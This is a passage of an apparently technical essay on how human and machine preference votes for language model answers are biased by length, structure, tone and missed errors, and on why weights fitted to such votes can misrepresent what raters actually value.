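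Other results from the same lawyers are mixed on whether they used length as a shortcut. They chose the better and longer document about as often when the gap was under 337 words (64.0%) as when it was over 962 words (65.7%). This looks more like a preference for length itself than for what the extra words contained, although 300 words may matter as much in an email as 1,000 do in a long memo. But the lawyers chose the longer document more often in the slower half of their evaluations (70.8%) than in the faster half (64.9%), which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had used length mainly to save time.

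Experience may matter too. Lawyers with at least 20 years in practice chose the better and longer document only 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years, but the senior group had only seven lawyers. They may have been less impressed by length, or may have disagreed with the prompts' standard for excellent legal work.

For other tasks, the lawyers scored each document against a checklist written by legal experts. The better document scored higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The checklists therefore favored the longer document much less, but they may also have missed much of what made it better.

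### Whether controlling for length removes real quality

These results support an objection to style control. If longer answers often win because they contain more information, the weight on length partly reflects quality, and adjusting for length unfairly lowers the scores of models that give more informative answers.

Ferrara and colleagues prove that it is impossible to tell from votes alone how much of the advantage is due to quality. In their model, a rater's choice depends on the quality of each answer plus a personal bias towards answers with some attribute, such as being long. In MultiPref, long answers have an advantage of 0.99 on the scale inside the sigmoid. All of it could be quality, a bias that every rater shares, or any mixture of the two. For example, adding 0.5 to the quality of every long answer and subtracting 0.5 from every rater's bias towards long answers leaves the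 probability of each vote unchanged.

Collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't help. If the dataset records who cast each vote, it can show that one rater favors long answers more than another does, but not whether the first favors them too much or the second too little. Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the shared bias from a few judgments by raters known to be unbiased, but someone would first have to decide how much an unbiased rater should favor long answers.

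One reply to the objection is that a correction doesn't have to remove the whole advantage of longer answers. The paper's method, BA-DPO, is a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an assistant on votes without a separate reward model. BA-DPO learns the raters' bias while training the assistant. Its bias estimate would have been 0.99 if it had treated every win by a longer answer as bias. The actual estimates were between 0.69 and 0.81, so the method attributed some of the advantage to the answers themselves.

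Training with ordinary DPO lengthened a small model's average answer from 289 to 385 tokens and a larger model's from 310 to 378. BA-DPO removed about half of the increase in both. An automated judge scored the larger model's answers slightly lower with BA-DPO than with DPO (6.1 compared with 6.5). But the judge's scores rose with answer length across all the methods, so the lower score may only mean that the answers were shorter.

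This shows that a correction can be partial, but not that it stops in the right place. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of stopping point normative. R-DPO, a cruder method that penalises length directly, can clearly go too far. It removed more of the increase, but its assistants came to favour the shorter answer when the other was much longer. With the penalty at its originally published strength, the small model's answers shrank to 138 tokens. With length no longer rewarded, the share of answers with Markdown rose to 70%, compared with 58% before training on the votes.

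LMSYS published its leaderboard with and without style control, which it presented as a way to see the effects of style and content separately. Readers who think thorough answers deserve their extra votes can use the uncontrolled ranking. A single fitted model with a weight on length doesn't offer that choice, and readers can't tell from the weight's size alone how much of it reflects useful content.

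### Changing one property at a time

An experiment can do better by changing the answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made counterfactual pairs for length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness to test whether reward models and people respond to these properties in the same way.

To make each pair, the researchers had GPT-4o answer a question and then rewrite the answer to increase one property. For length, they told it to make the answer longer and change nothing else. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to undo the increase, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. Any side effects of GPT-4o's rewriting should therefore appear in both.

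The researchers made 100 pairs for each property, and three people judged each pair. Paid raters judged the pairs for four of the properties. They could choose either version or call a tie, and had to explain their choice. The vagueness pairs used technical questions about language processing, so three of the researchers judged those. Four reward models scored the same pairs.

A majority of the human judges preferred the longer version in 33.7% of the pairs, while the reward models preferred it in 60.1%. Ties may explain part of this gap. A pair counts as favouring the longer version only if a majority chose it, so ties lower the human figure, while the reward models' numerical scores hardly ever tie.

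The low human figure is surprising because much longer answers won 73% of the time in MultiPref. The raters in the two studies saw different questions and answers, and having to explain each choice may have made Bharadwaj's raters more careful. But the most natural explanation is that longer answers usually win because of the content they add. When a rewriting model lengthens an answer without being asked to add substance, people mostly don't favor the longer version.

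However, GPT-4o did not keep the content perfectly constant. In the published example, the shorter version says that exercise is good for the heart and muscles and helps with stress. The longer version adds details about jogging, 30 minutes a day and cortisol, but packs everything into one clumsy sentence. Some judges may have rejected it for its clumsiness rather than its length.

The reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. Models and people agreed more on structure than on any of the other four properties. People may find lists easier to read, which is a real benefit, although individual raters differ on whether they prefer lists or paragraphs.

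The result is compatible with the small weight on lists in Chatbot Arena. That weight measures the effect of having relatively more list items than the other answer, and a reader may want a list without wanting a longer one. However, for the structure pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues print the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be. This is probably a copying error in the appendix, but if they used that instruction, the pairs did not isolate structure.

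Across all five properties, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. Some disagreement is unavoidable, since a second panel of three people would not always agree with the first. But for jargon and vagueness, the rate was above 50%.

### How training magnifies a weak preference

Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that reward models exaggerate weak patterns in their training data. On the test pairs, the difference in length had a correlation of 0.67 with the reward models' choices and −0.09 with people's. The 0.67 correlation can be this high even though the models chose the longer version only 60.1% of the time, because it also depends on how much longer one version was. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, length was about as weakly correlated with the labels as it was with people's choices on the test pairs.

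Choosing answers by reward model score probably exaggerates raters' formatting preferences somewhat. Suppose raters choose the answer with a list 55% of the time when two answers are otherwise equal. A reward model that has learned this perfectly will score the list version 0.2 higher, because sigmoid(0.2) is about 0.55. A developer who always keeps the higher-scoring answer will then get the list version from every such pair.

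Training an assistant on the votes can have a similar effect. In the theory behind DPO, a reward advantage of c multiplies the odds that the assistant gives one answer instead of another by e^(c/β), where β sets how strongly training holds the assistant to its earlier behaviour. If c is 0.7 and β is 0.2, the odds rise by a factor of 33, so an assistant that used to give the two answers equally often would give the favoured one 97% of the time.

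Ferrara and colleagues observed this with simulated raters. They ended each answer with a signature and gave the raters biases towards certain kinds of first name. When two answers differed only in the name, the one signed with a name that earlier studies had classed as typically Black won by about 2 to 1. The small model's probability of signing with such a name rose from 52% before DPO to 99% after.

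The effect was less uniform with the real raters of MultiPref. They had favoured length and formatting equally, but DPO made answers much longer while hardly changing how many contained Markdown. The strength of a preference in the votes therefore poorly predicts how much training will magnify it.

Magnification also explains less of the difference between reward models and people than Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest. The training labels slightly favoured shorter answers, so they contained no preference for length that the models could magnify. Raters may have preferred detailed answers and rejected padded ones, which would leave little overall correlation between length and preference, and the models may then have scored padding as if it were detail.

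Jargon does not fit the explanation either. When only one of two training answers contained jargon, the labels favoured it 54.4% of the time. On the test pairs, the reward models chose the answer with jargon 47.5% of the time and people chose it 20.9% of the time. The models favoured jargon no more than their training labels did, and the labels already differed from people's choices.

The models seem to magnify the preference for structure in the training labels. Where only one answer had structure, it was labelled better in 65.5% of the training pairs, and the models chose it in 89.5% of the test pairs. But when people saw structure in isolation, they liked it as much as the models did.

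### Who labelled the training data

Most of the training labels came from machines, although Bharadwaj and colleagues describe them as human preferences. All four reward models were trained on a collection that Liu, Zeng and colleagues assembled from public datasets for *Skywork-Reward* (2024).

| Source of the pairs | Number of pairs | Who or what supplied the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four datasets) | 59,539 | ArmoRM, a reward model |
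| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | People |

People supplied the labels for 13,930 of the 81,973 pairs, or 17%, but not all of those labels were preferences. For WildGuardMix, people labeled whether a question was harmful and whether the answer refused it. Liu and colleagues then applied a rule that a refusal wins if the question was harmful and loses if it was not. Only the HelpSteer2 pairs, about 9% of the total, came from people rating how helpful the answers were. The four reward models used a revised version of the collection, where the shares may differ somewhat.

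For the Magpie pairs, ArmoRM scored five answers to each question, and the highest-scoring answer became the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser. A slight preference in ArmoRM could therefore decide a label, and the next reward model would learn from labels that exaggerated that preference. Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often scored answers from a small Llama model above those from much larger models. They attributed this to a bias in ArmoRM and manually subtracted a little from the smaller model's scores when choosing which pairs to keep.

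So these reward models' preference for jargon, which people do not share, may come from having learned from another model. The comparison between models and people on the test pairs is still valid, because people did judge those pairs. But the study gives little evidence about how reward models trained on human votes behave.

### Retraining on counterfactual examples

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer showed a given property and had GPT-4o add the property to the losing answer. The original winner remained the winner, so the model learned that adding length or jargon does not turn a losing answer into a winner. Training on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per property, plus some ordinary examples for structure and jargon, was enough to change the models' choices.

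Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. For length it fell by only 3.4 points. The models' scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

Retraining slightly increased the models' disagreement with people on structure, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and on sycophancy, from 40.6% to 44.4%. The new examples for each property always put it in the losing answer, which trained the models to penalize it. That helped where the models had favored a property more than people did, but before retraining they favored structure about as much as people did, and sycophancy less.

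When the researchers retrained the models on length, jargon and vagueness together, the share of pairs in which the models chose the longer version fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above the 33.7% for people. The share in which they chose the version with more jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the human figure of 20.9%. Measuring what people prefer on controlled pairs before retraining would show which properties need correcting and by how much.

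### Weights read off a reward model

Fitting an interpretable preference model to a reward model's choices makes it easy to collect millions of judgments, but the resulting weights can misrepresent what people prefer. In the length pairs, the reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time. If being the longer version were the only attribute, their choices would give it a weight of about +0.4, while the human majority's choices would give it about −0.7. Ties account for some of the difference, but a reader of the first weight would conclude that people like padding, when the human judges mostly did not prefer it.

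Machine judges can rely on surface features more or less than people do. Yang and colleagues tried to predict choices between legal documents from such features alone, including word count, sentence length and the numbers of headings and list items. The predictions scored 0.67 for the lawyers, 0.75 for GPT-5.4 mini and 0.57 for the larger GPT-5.4, where 0.5 is chance. Weights fitted to the two models' choices could therefore misrepresent the lawyers' preferences in opposite directions.

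## How a rater's shortcut ends up in the fitted weights

Weights fitted to people's own votes can also misrepresent what those people value. A little algebra shows how a rater who cares only about accuracy can get a larger weight on assertiveness than on accuracy.

### Two raters with the same weights

Let A be an answer's true accuracy and T its assertiveness. The rater has no direct access to A and forms an impression of it:

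perceived accuracy = r·A + k·T

Here r is the share of a real difference in accuracy that the rater notices, and k is how much extra accuracy the rater infers from a more assertive tone. A perfect fact-checker has r = 1 and k = 0. Hosking and colleagues' raters reported far fewer errors than the researchers found, especially in assertive outputs, so their r was evidently well below 1 and their k was probably positive.

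Suppose the rater cares about accuracy with strength a and enjoys an assertive tone for its own sake with strength b. The answer's appeal to the rater is then

a·(r·A + k·T) + b·T = (a·r)·A + (a·k + b)·T

We assume, as in the compositional preference model, that a sigmoid converts the difference in appeal between two answers into the probability that the rater votes for one over the other. With enough votes and correct scores for both attributes, a regression will then give a weight of a·r on accuracy and a·k + b on assertiveness. Missed errors reduce the weight on accuracy, and the rater's trust in a firm tone adds to the weight on assertiveness.

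A hypothetical rater, Dana, cares only about accuracy (a = 2, b = 0). She notices 30% of any difference in accuracy (r = 0.3) and takes a firm tone as a sign of accuracy (k = 0.5). Her weights are 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 on accuracy and 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 on assertiveness. Another rater, Karl, sees accuracy perfectly but cares about it less (a = 0.6), and he likes assertive answers even when he knows they are wrong (b = 1.0), so his weights are also 0.6 and 1.0.

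Suppose "Exactly twelve minutes" is one unit less accurate and one unit more assertive than the hedged correct answer about sunlight. Its advantage is −0.6 + 1.0 = 0.4 for both raters, and sigmoid(0.4) is about 0.60, so each picks the wrong answer about 60% of the time. Dana and Karl also have the same probabilities on every other pair of answers, so they can't be told apart from their votes, however many there are. The regression gives only two weights, but there are four unknowns. The table includes two of the many other raters who fit the same weights.

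| Rater | a | b | r | k | Weight on accuracy | Weight on assertiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, who cares only about accuracy | 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Karl, who likes an assertive tone | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Ines, who dislikes an assertive tone | 3 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Viktor, who wants wrong answers | −2 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Ines has a weight of 1.0 on a tone she dislikes because she mistakes it for a sign of accuracy, which she values highly. Viktor wants wrong answers but mistakes right answers for wrong ones, so he votes like someone who wants right answers.

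Random errors distort the comparison between attributes less than shortcuts do. If Dana sometimes misjudges accuracy for reasons unrelated to tone, her votes become less predictable and both weights shrink by about the same factor, so their ratio barely changes.

### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

The four raters illustrate a general theorem from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). The paper describes a person by a reward function, which records what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. In the example, a and b belong to the reward function, and r and k to the planner. An observer who knows exactly how the person would act in every situation still cannot work out the reward function, because for any behaviour and any reward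 function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well doesn't help here, because some of the simplest accounts of a person's behaviour are absurd. In these accounts, the person wants nothing and acts this way regardless, wants exactly what they do and always succeeds, or wants the opposite and always fails. Any sensible account also has a counterpart of about the same complexity in which both the wants and the planner are reversed, as Viktor's are compared with Dana's. A realistic account is longer because it has to specify each bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine.

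That last step is an informal argument, and how simple an account is depends partly on the language used to describe it. In the example, though, the account of Karl is simpler than the account of Dana because it involves no misperception, so an analyst who prefers simple accounts would mistake Dana for Karl.

To choose among the accounts, the observer needs assumptions about what people want or how they reason, which the observer cannot get from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Most of us would reject Viktor at once, although nothing in his votes rules him out. Anyone who reads a weight as a value also makes the normative assumption that raters perceive every attribute correctly. The theorem describes the worst case, in which the observer knows nothing about how people reason. Researchers know quite a lot about how raters misjudge answers, so fairly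 modest assumptions may be enough.

### Asking raters what they perceived

The most direct way to tell Dana and Karl apart is to ask them which answer is more accurate as well as which one they prefer. Regressing each rater's votes on their own accuracy judgements and on assertiveness gives a and b, which are 2 and 0 for Dana and 0.6 and 1.0 for Karl. Regressing those judgements on independently checked accuracy and on assertiveness gives r and k.

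In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected this kind of data from language models acting as judges. They had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes, with a separate query for each attribute. They left two models out of the main comparison because their attribute judgements depended heavily on which answer came first. When two of the remaining models chose different winners, they still agreed 85.9% of the time on which answer had more of a given attribute. For instance, the 19 models split 11 to 8 over which of two home workouts was better, but all judged the same one more specific. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the models weighing the attributes differently.

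Factual accuracy was an exception. Models that chose different winners agreed on which answer was more accurate only 64.2% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The judges often rated the answers differently on the attribute that matters most for telling Dana from Karl. Yet they agreed 89.2% of the time on which answer had more hallucinations (invented facts), so the wording of the question may matter a lot.

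Cao and colleagues also tested seven people on 21 pairs that the models had disagreed about. The people agreed about attributes 92.8% of the time and about the winner 57.6% of the time. But agreement doesn't show that a judgement is correct, because a panel of raters like Dana would all agree that the confident answer was the more accurate one.

A rater's report of what they perceived can also be wrong. Hosking and colleagues found that raters were quicker to mark factual errors in outputs irrelevant to the prompt. Karl might likewise call an answer accurate because he likes it, which would make him look like Dana. Asking for the accuracy judgement in a separate session, before the vote, should reduce this.

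Telling both raters which answer is wrong would also distinguish them, since only Dana would change her mind. Some evidence suggests that tone has less effect on judgements of accuracy when people can see the right answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* gave nine people reference answers and had them mark 100 answers as correct or incorrect, with three people for each style of wording. They were right 87.3% of the time for plain and emphatic wording and 87.0% for hedged wording. In the example's terms, k was close to zero. The experiment didn't measure b, because nobody asked these people which wording they preferred.

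### Missing attributes

If the preference model leaves out assertiveness, Dana's weight on it passes to the measured attributes that vary with it. In a linear regression with one measured and one missing attribute, the rule is

fitted weight = true weight + (weight of the missing attribute × its average change per unit of the measured one)

Suppose detail has a true weight of 0.2 and assertiveness 1.0, and answers one unit more detailed are on average half a unit more assertive. If the model leaves out assertiveness, the fitted weight on detail becomes 0.2 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.7. Someone reading the fitted weights would conclude that people care a lot about detail.

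The rule is exact in linear regression but approximate in logistic regression, because the part of assertiveness that detail does not predict makes the votes look more random, which shrinks the fitted weight somewhat. If the differences in both attributes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the logistic weight is about 0.62.

Omitting an attribute can also hide something the rater cares about. In some collections of answers, the cautious ones are more accurate, as they were in Hosking and colleagues' second study. Suppose that answers one unit more accurate are on average 0.6 units less assertive. If the model omits assertiveness, Dana's fitted weight on accuracy becomes 0.6 + 1.0 × (−0.6) = 0, even though accuracy is the only thing she cares about. If the assistants hedge mainly when they are wrong, the same omission would exaggerate her weight on accuracy.

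Scoring the missing attribute and refitting the model works only for attributes that someone has thought of. Counterfactual pairs also hold unlisted properties constant, if the rewriting changes only the attribute being tested.

### Errors in the attribute scores

The calculations so far assume correct accuracy scores. In practice a language model usually supplies them, and it may respond to tone much as raters do. Suppose that its factuality score is

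F = A + 0.5·T

while the votes still follow 0.6·A + 1.0·T. Substituting A = F − 0.5·T turns this into

0.6·F + 0.7·T

The weight on assertiveness drops from 1.0 to 0.7 because the factuality score already contains some of the tone. If the preference model has no assertiveness attribute, factuality absorbs more of the effect of tone. With accuracy and assertiveness uncorrelated and equally variable, a linear regression would give factuality a weight of 0.88. Nearly a third of that weight exists only because the rater and the scoring model both respond to tone, so it overstates the rater's concern for facts.

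*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* measured how much tone affects such scores in models from 2024 and earlier. Each model received a question, a reference answer and an answer to mark as correct or incorrect, so it could mark the answer without relying much on tone. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers when they were plainly worded, but 73.7% when they expressed doubt. For GPT-3.5, which supplied one of Go and colleagues' two sets of scores, acceptance fell from 82.6% to 77.4%. Emphatic wording lowered it almost as much, to 77.9%, so a more confident tone doesn't always raise the score. Larger models were generally less sensitive, and GPT-4 Turbo slightly favoured the hedged versions. Go and colleagues gave their scoring models no reference answers, which probably allowed tone to affect the scores more.

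Scores for different attributes can also influence one another. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues had language models judge various chatbots overall and on five criteria. Across the chatbots, the overall score correlated at 0.999 with the style score and 0.881 with the correctness score. These correlations may arise because better chatbots are better at everything, but the judges also reacted weakly to errors. Changing one important fact in each of a chatbot's answers lowered its overall score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024), Hu, Gao and colleagues tested more directly whether scores influence one another. They altered texts in 18 ways, each aimed at a particular quality, and found that models confused the criteria.

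Some of the confusion comes from requesting several scores at once. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports that a model's score for coherence changed with its place in a list of four, because later scores shifted towards earlier ones. Go and colleagues avoided this by using a separate prompt for each attribute. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does the same to limit the halo effect, in which a general impression affects every score. But even with separate prompts, an assertive tone can still influence a model each time it reads the answer.

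The remaining halo effect is hard to measure because people who write well in one respect often write well in others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tried to remove these real differences from essay scores and measure the correlation left over. For the same human graders, that correlation ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the calibration used only human scores, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included scores from language models. Halo estimates from different studies are therefore not comparable.

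Independent fact-checks would resolve the question for factuality. Once a sample of answers has been checked, a developer can regress the model's factuality score on true accuracy and assertiveness, and then correct the score for assertiveness. The checks should examine each answer piece by piece. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) inserted growing numbers of errors into texts and found that methods with an explicit checking procedure, such as classifying each sentence separately, tracked the errors more reliably than a language model acting as a judge.

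### Correlated attributes

Even when every attribute is included and scored correctly, overlap between attributes can make the split of weight between them arbitrary. Suppose that detail and length always increase by the same amount and have a combined effect of 1.0. Weights of 1.0 and 0, 0 and 1.0, or 0.5 and 0.5 all predict the same votes.

Many regressions use a penalty on large weights to choose between such splits. An L2 penalty is the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 for the uneven split and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for the even one, so the regression produces the even split. An L1 penalty, which the Lasso uses, is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for both. When the correlation is high but not perfect, the Lasso tends to keep one attribute and drop the other, and small accidents in the data can determine which. We can't learn from either penalty whether raters care about detail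 or length.

Go and colleagues chose the type and strength of the penalty by how well each version predicted held-out votes. That is sensible for prediction, but it doesn't recover the raters' reasons. Helpfulness had almost no weight when Flan-T5 was the scorer. Yet answers picked by the helpfulness score alone beat randomly chosen answers 70.7% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the full model and 75.4% for a version with six inputs. The near-zero weight shows only that helpfulness added little to the other scores, several of which measured much the same thing.

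Helpfulness had a much larger weight with GPT-3.5 as the scorer, probably mostly because the two models measured different things as helpfulness and because the attribute scores overlapped differently within each set. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. With 20,000 comparisons, sampling error should move most weights by a few hundredths at most, unless an attribute nearly duplicates others.

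Bang, Kim and Min (2026) give a more extreme example from Amazon software reviews in *Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System*. They had a small language model score reviews on four attributes, added word count as a fifth, and used all five to predict how many customers had marked each review as helpful. The table compares the weights from a linear regression with those from their own method, after rescaling so that the absolute values add up to about 1.

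| Attribute of the review | Linear regression | Bang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Expertise | −0.10 | 0.17 |
| Specificity | −0.07 | 0.18 |
| Clarity of opinion | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Consistency | 0.00 | −0.07 |

In the regression, length gets 79% of the weight and expertise counts against a review. Bang and colleagues call this counterintuitive because earlier research found that expertise and specificity make reviews more helpful. Their method compares the reviews that got the most votes with those that got the fewest, one attribute at a time, and gives more weight to attributes on which the two groups differ more.

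Expertise has a positive sign in the right-hand column because the popular reviews had higher expertise scores. Its sign in the regression is negative because, among reviews of equal length and with equal scores on the other attributes, those with higher expertise scores tended to get slightly fewer votes. Both can be true if knowledgeable customers write longer reviews. Bang and colleagues' weights ranked the reviews better, with a rank correlation of about 0.43 compared with 0.38, but the regression's scores had the higher ordinary correlation with the vote counts (0.22 compared with 0.19 or less). Their weights are more plausible, but a method that favours plausible weights would also hide a real tendency among voters to reward length.

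Errors in the scores probably also increased the weight on length. The word count is exact, while the expertise scores came from a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, and Bang and colleagues note that such scores tend to bunch in the middle of the scale. Suppose readers care only about expertise, so that its true weight is 1.0 and the true weight of length is 0. Suppose also that expertise and length have a correlation of 0.6, and that half of the variation in the expertise scores is noise. A linear regression would then give expertise a weight of 0.39 and length a weight of 0.37.

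A better scorer would remove this error, but more reviews of the same kind would not. Adding short expert reviews and long uninformed ones would make it easier to separate the two attributes.

### What a weighted sum hides

A weighted sum assumes that one more unit of an attribute is always worth the same, however good the answer is otherwise. Kitch and Shah (2026) prove in *Learning What Evaluators Value* that if this assumption is wrong, the weights can put attributes in the wrong order, or rank one above another when both matter equally.

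The proof relies on examples like this one. A rater gives an answer 1 point if it is both accurate and clear, and 0 otherwise, so the two attributes matter equally. The data contain 10 answers that are both, 30 that are accurate but unclear, and 10 that are clear but inaccurate. The best-fitting weighted sum without a constant term gives accuracy a weight of 0.14 and clarity 0.43. Accuracy gets the lower weight only because the data contain more answers that are accurate but unclear than answers that are clear but inaccurate.

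Kitch and Shah found a similar interaction in 75,859 peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Reviewers score each paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and give an overall rating out of 10. One more point on a criterion raised the overall rating by about 0.4 when the other scores were 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 when they were 3 or 4. A single weight would overstate the value of improving a weak paper and understate the value of improving a strong one.

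In Tripadvisor hotel ratings, how much an attribute affected the overall rating depended on the attribute's own level. With the other ratings at three stars, raising service from one star to two improved the overall rating considerably, while raising it from four to five made almost no difference.

Kitch and Shah replace the weighted sum with a more flexible model that assumes only that a higher score on an attribute never lowers the overall rating. For all Tripadvisor users in 2019, its prediction error was just 12% lower than the weighted sum's. Most of the weighted sum's error came from differences between users that no such model could predict, and the flexible model removed an estimated 69% of the rest. A weighted sum can therefore predict ratings almost as well as a better model while describing the raters' priorities much less accurately.

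The flexible model needs a lot of data and doesn't produce a single weight for each attribute. Its one assumption is reasonable for accuracy but doubtful for length, since an answer can be too long. The study also used overall ratings, whereas preference datasets mostly contain choices between two answers. But the compositional preference model scores each answer with a weighted sum before comparing the two, so the same problem can arise.

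Dana's behaviour is unlikely to be linear either. She has no reason to rely on tone for a sum she can do in her head, but may rely on it heavily for a question about drug doses. A single weight on assertiveness would average over these cases and depend on how many questions of each kind the dataset contained. If the dataset recorded how easily raters could check each answer, separate regressions for questions with easy-to-check and hard-to-check answers would show the difference. They would also help distinguish her from Karl, whose weight on assertiveness should be about the same in both.

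## How much weight errors get in votes from real conversations

Errors should get a low weight in votes from ordinary conversations if many raters are like Dana, who cares about accuracy but often can't see it, or like Karl, who cares less. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) estimated this weight from Chatbot Arena votes and concluded that people are less sensitive to errors than advanced language models are.

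### Scoring 29 properties

Li and colleagues used 5,240 pairs of answers to single questions, leaving out ties. They sampled ten kinds of task, such as code, creative writing and advice, plus a group of 400 unsafe requests. They fitted a separate model to each group.

GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models, scored both answers from 0 to 3 on properties such as clarity, friendliness and admitting limits. A program counted the words. To find errors, GPT-4-Turbo wrote its own answer as a reference, then listed each answer's factual errors, contradictions, and math and coding mistakes, and graded each as minor, moderate or severe. The researchers excluded cases where its output indicated that it could not reliably detect errors.

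The researchers then scored each of the 29 properties +1 if answer A did better than answer B, −1 if it did worse and 0 if they were equal. An answer with one fewer severe error than its rival therefore gets the same +1 as an answer with five fewer. They fitted a Bayesian logistic regression with a Laplace prior, which pulls every weight towards zero unless the votes provide enough evidence to move it. They then put each weight through the sigmoid function to get the chance that an answer wins if it is better on that property and equal on all the others. A 50% chance means the property has no effect.

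They did the same for 32 language models acting as judges. Each model had to name the answer that better addressed the user's query, and the researchers averaged its preferences over both answer orders. The table shows the average effect of having fewer errors.

| Severity of the errors | People | GPT-4-Turbo | Highest of the other 31 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 49.0% | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| Moderate | 52.5% | 58.0% | 55.7% |
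| Severe | 62.9% | 76.2% | 65.3% |

For severe errors, the percentages correspond to weights of about 0.53 for people and 1.16 for GPT-4-Turbo.

### Whether people care less about errors

Avoiding severe errors ranks high among the properties that win votes, although the percentages give a different impression. Having fewer severe errors was among people's three most preferred properties in 8 of the 11 groups, and came first in four of them, including exam questions and general knowledge. For GPT-4-Turbo, it was in the top three in all 11 groups. People's weights were often smaller than GPT-4-Turbo's, probably in part because the votes come from many people who want different things. The fitted models predicted 87% of GPT-4-Turbo's choices but only 78% of people's.

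The three exceptions were advice, code and practical writing such as emails. For code, people's top three were novelty, rich information and length. Someone who doesn't run a program may miss its bugs but can easily see how long it is.

The comparison also favours GPT-4-Turbo because it supplied the error labels. If it has a date wrong, the same mistake may lead it to flag the correct date as an error and vote against the answer that gives it. This would look like sensitivity to errors, and a person who voted for the correct date would look careless. If it overlooks an error, its vote for the faulty answer doesn't count against it. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) includes an example of such an oversight, where GPT-4o gave full marks for correctness to a solution with the wrong final answer.

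On severe errors, GPT-4-Turbo is 11 points above the next model, and none of the other 31 models is more than 2.4 points above people. We would expect this if the labels favoured GPT-4-Turbo, but it was also one of the strongest models tested. Labels from a different source would help distinguish between these explanations.

Wrong labels probably explain only part of the gap between GPT-4-Turbo and people. Four authors checked 50 pairs and agreed with 160 of the 188 errors that GPT-4-Turbo had flagged, or 85%. If 15% of the differences in severe errors were false, and people split evenly on those but matched GPT-4-Turbo's rate of 76% on the rest, they would choose the answer labeled better 0.85 × 76 + 0.15 × 50 = 72% of the time. That would account for about 4 points of the 13-point gap.

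Errors that voters missed could account for the rest. If voters penalized severe errors as heavily as GPT-4-Turbo did but noticed only three in five, the figure would fall from 72% to about 63%, which is what Li and colleagues found. Missing two in five is plausible, given how often Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted wrong answers. But the figure could also be 63% if voters noticed every severe error and penalized them less.

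The result for minor errors is even harder to interpret. A figure near 50% fits voters who don't mind a small mistake as well as voters who never saw it. GPT-4-Turbo's own figure was also near 50%, although it had listed these errors itself. (It did not have the list in front of it when it voted.)

Minor errors were also uncommon, at about one for every four answers, so the prior strongly influences their weight. Suppose 100 pairs in a group differ only in minor errors, and the answer with fewer errors wins 60 of them. With the prior that Li and colleagues used, the estimated win rate would be about 53% instead of 60%.

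Some of the penalty for errors probably appears under other properties. In one example, a user asks for a day's itinerary in Paris without museums, and one answer includes a museum. GPT-4-Turbo recorded this as a moderate error, as a failure to satisfy the user's constraints and as opposition to the user's stance. If including the museum reduced the answer's votes, the regression would divide that effect among three properties, only one of which is called an error. The same answer gives the date as June 11th, 2021, a Friday, although the user had asked for a Saturday. GPT-4-Turbo flagged the date as a minor error, but only because the user hadn't specified a year.

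The itinerary also suggests a way to tell whether voters don't care about errors or don't notice them. The user can see at once that the plan includes a museum, but may have to search to learn that a restaurant isn't vegan. Li and colleagues recorded the type of each error, so one could refit the model with separate weights for errors that contradict the request and errors of fact. If voters punished the visible errors much more than hidden ones of similar severity, the low average weight would come largely from errors they had missed.

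### Answers that admit limits

Admitting limits was among the three properties people liked least in 9 of the 11 groups. The dislike was especially clear for unsafe requests and for conversation, which includes small talk and value judgements. Someone who treated the weight as a measure of what people value would conclude that they don't want a model to be honest about what it can't do.

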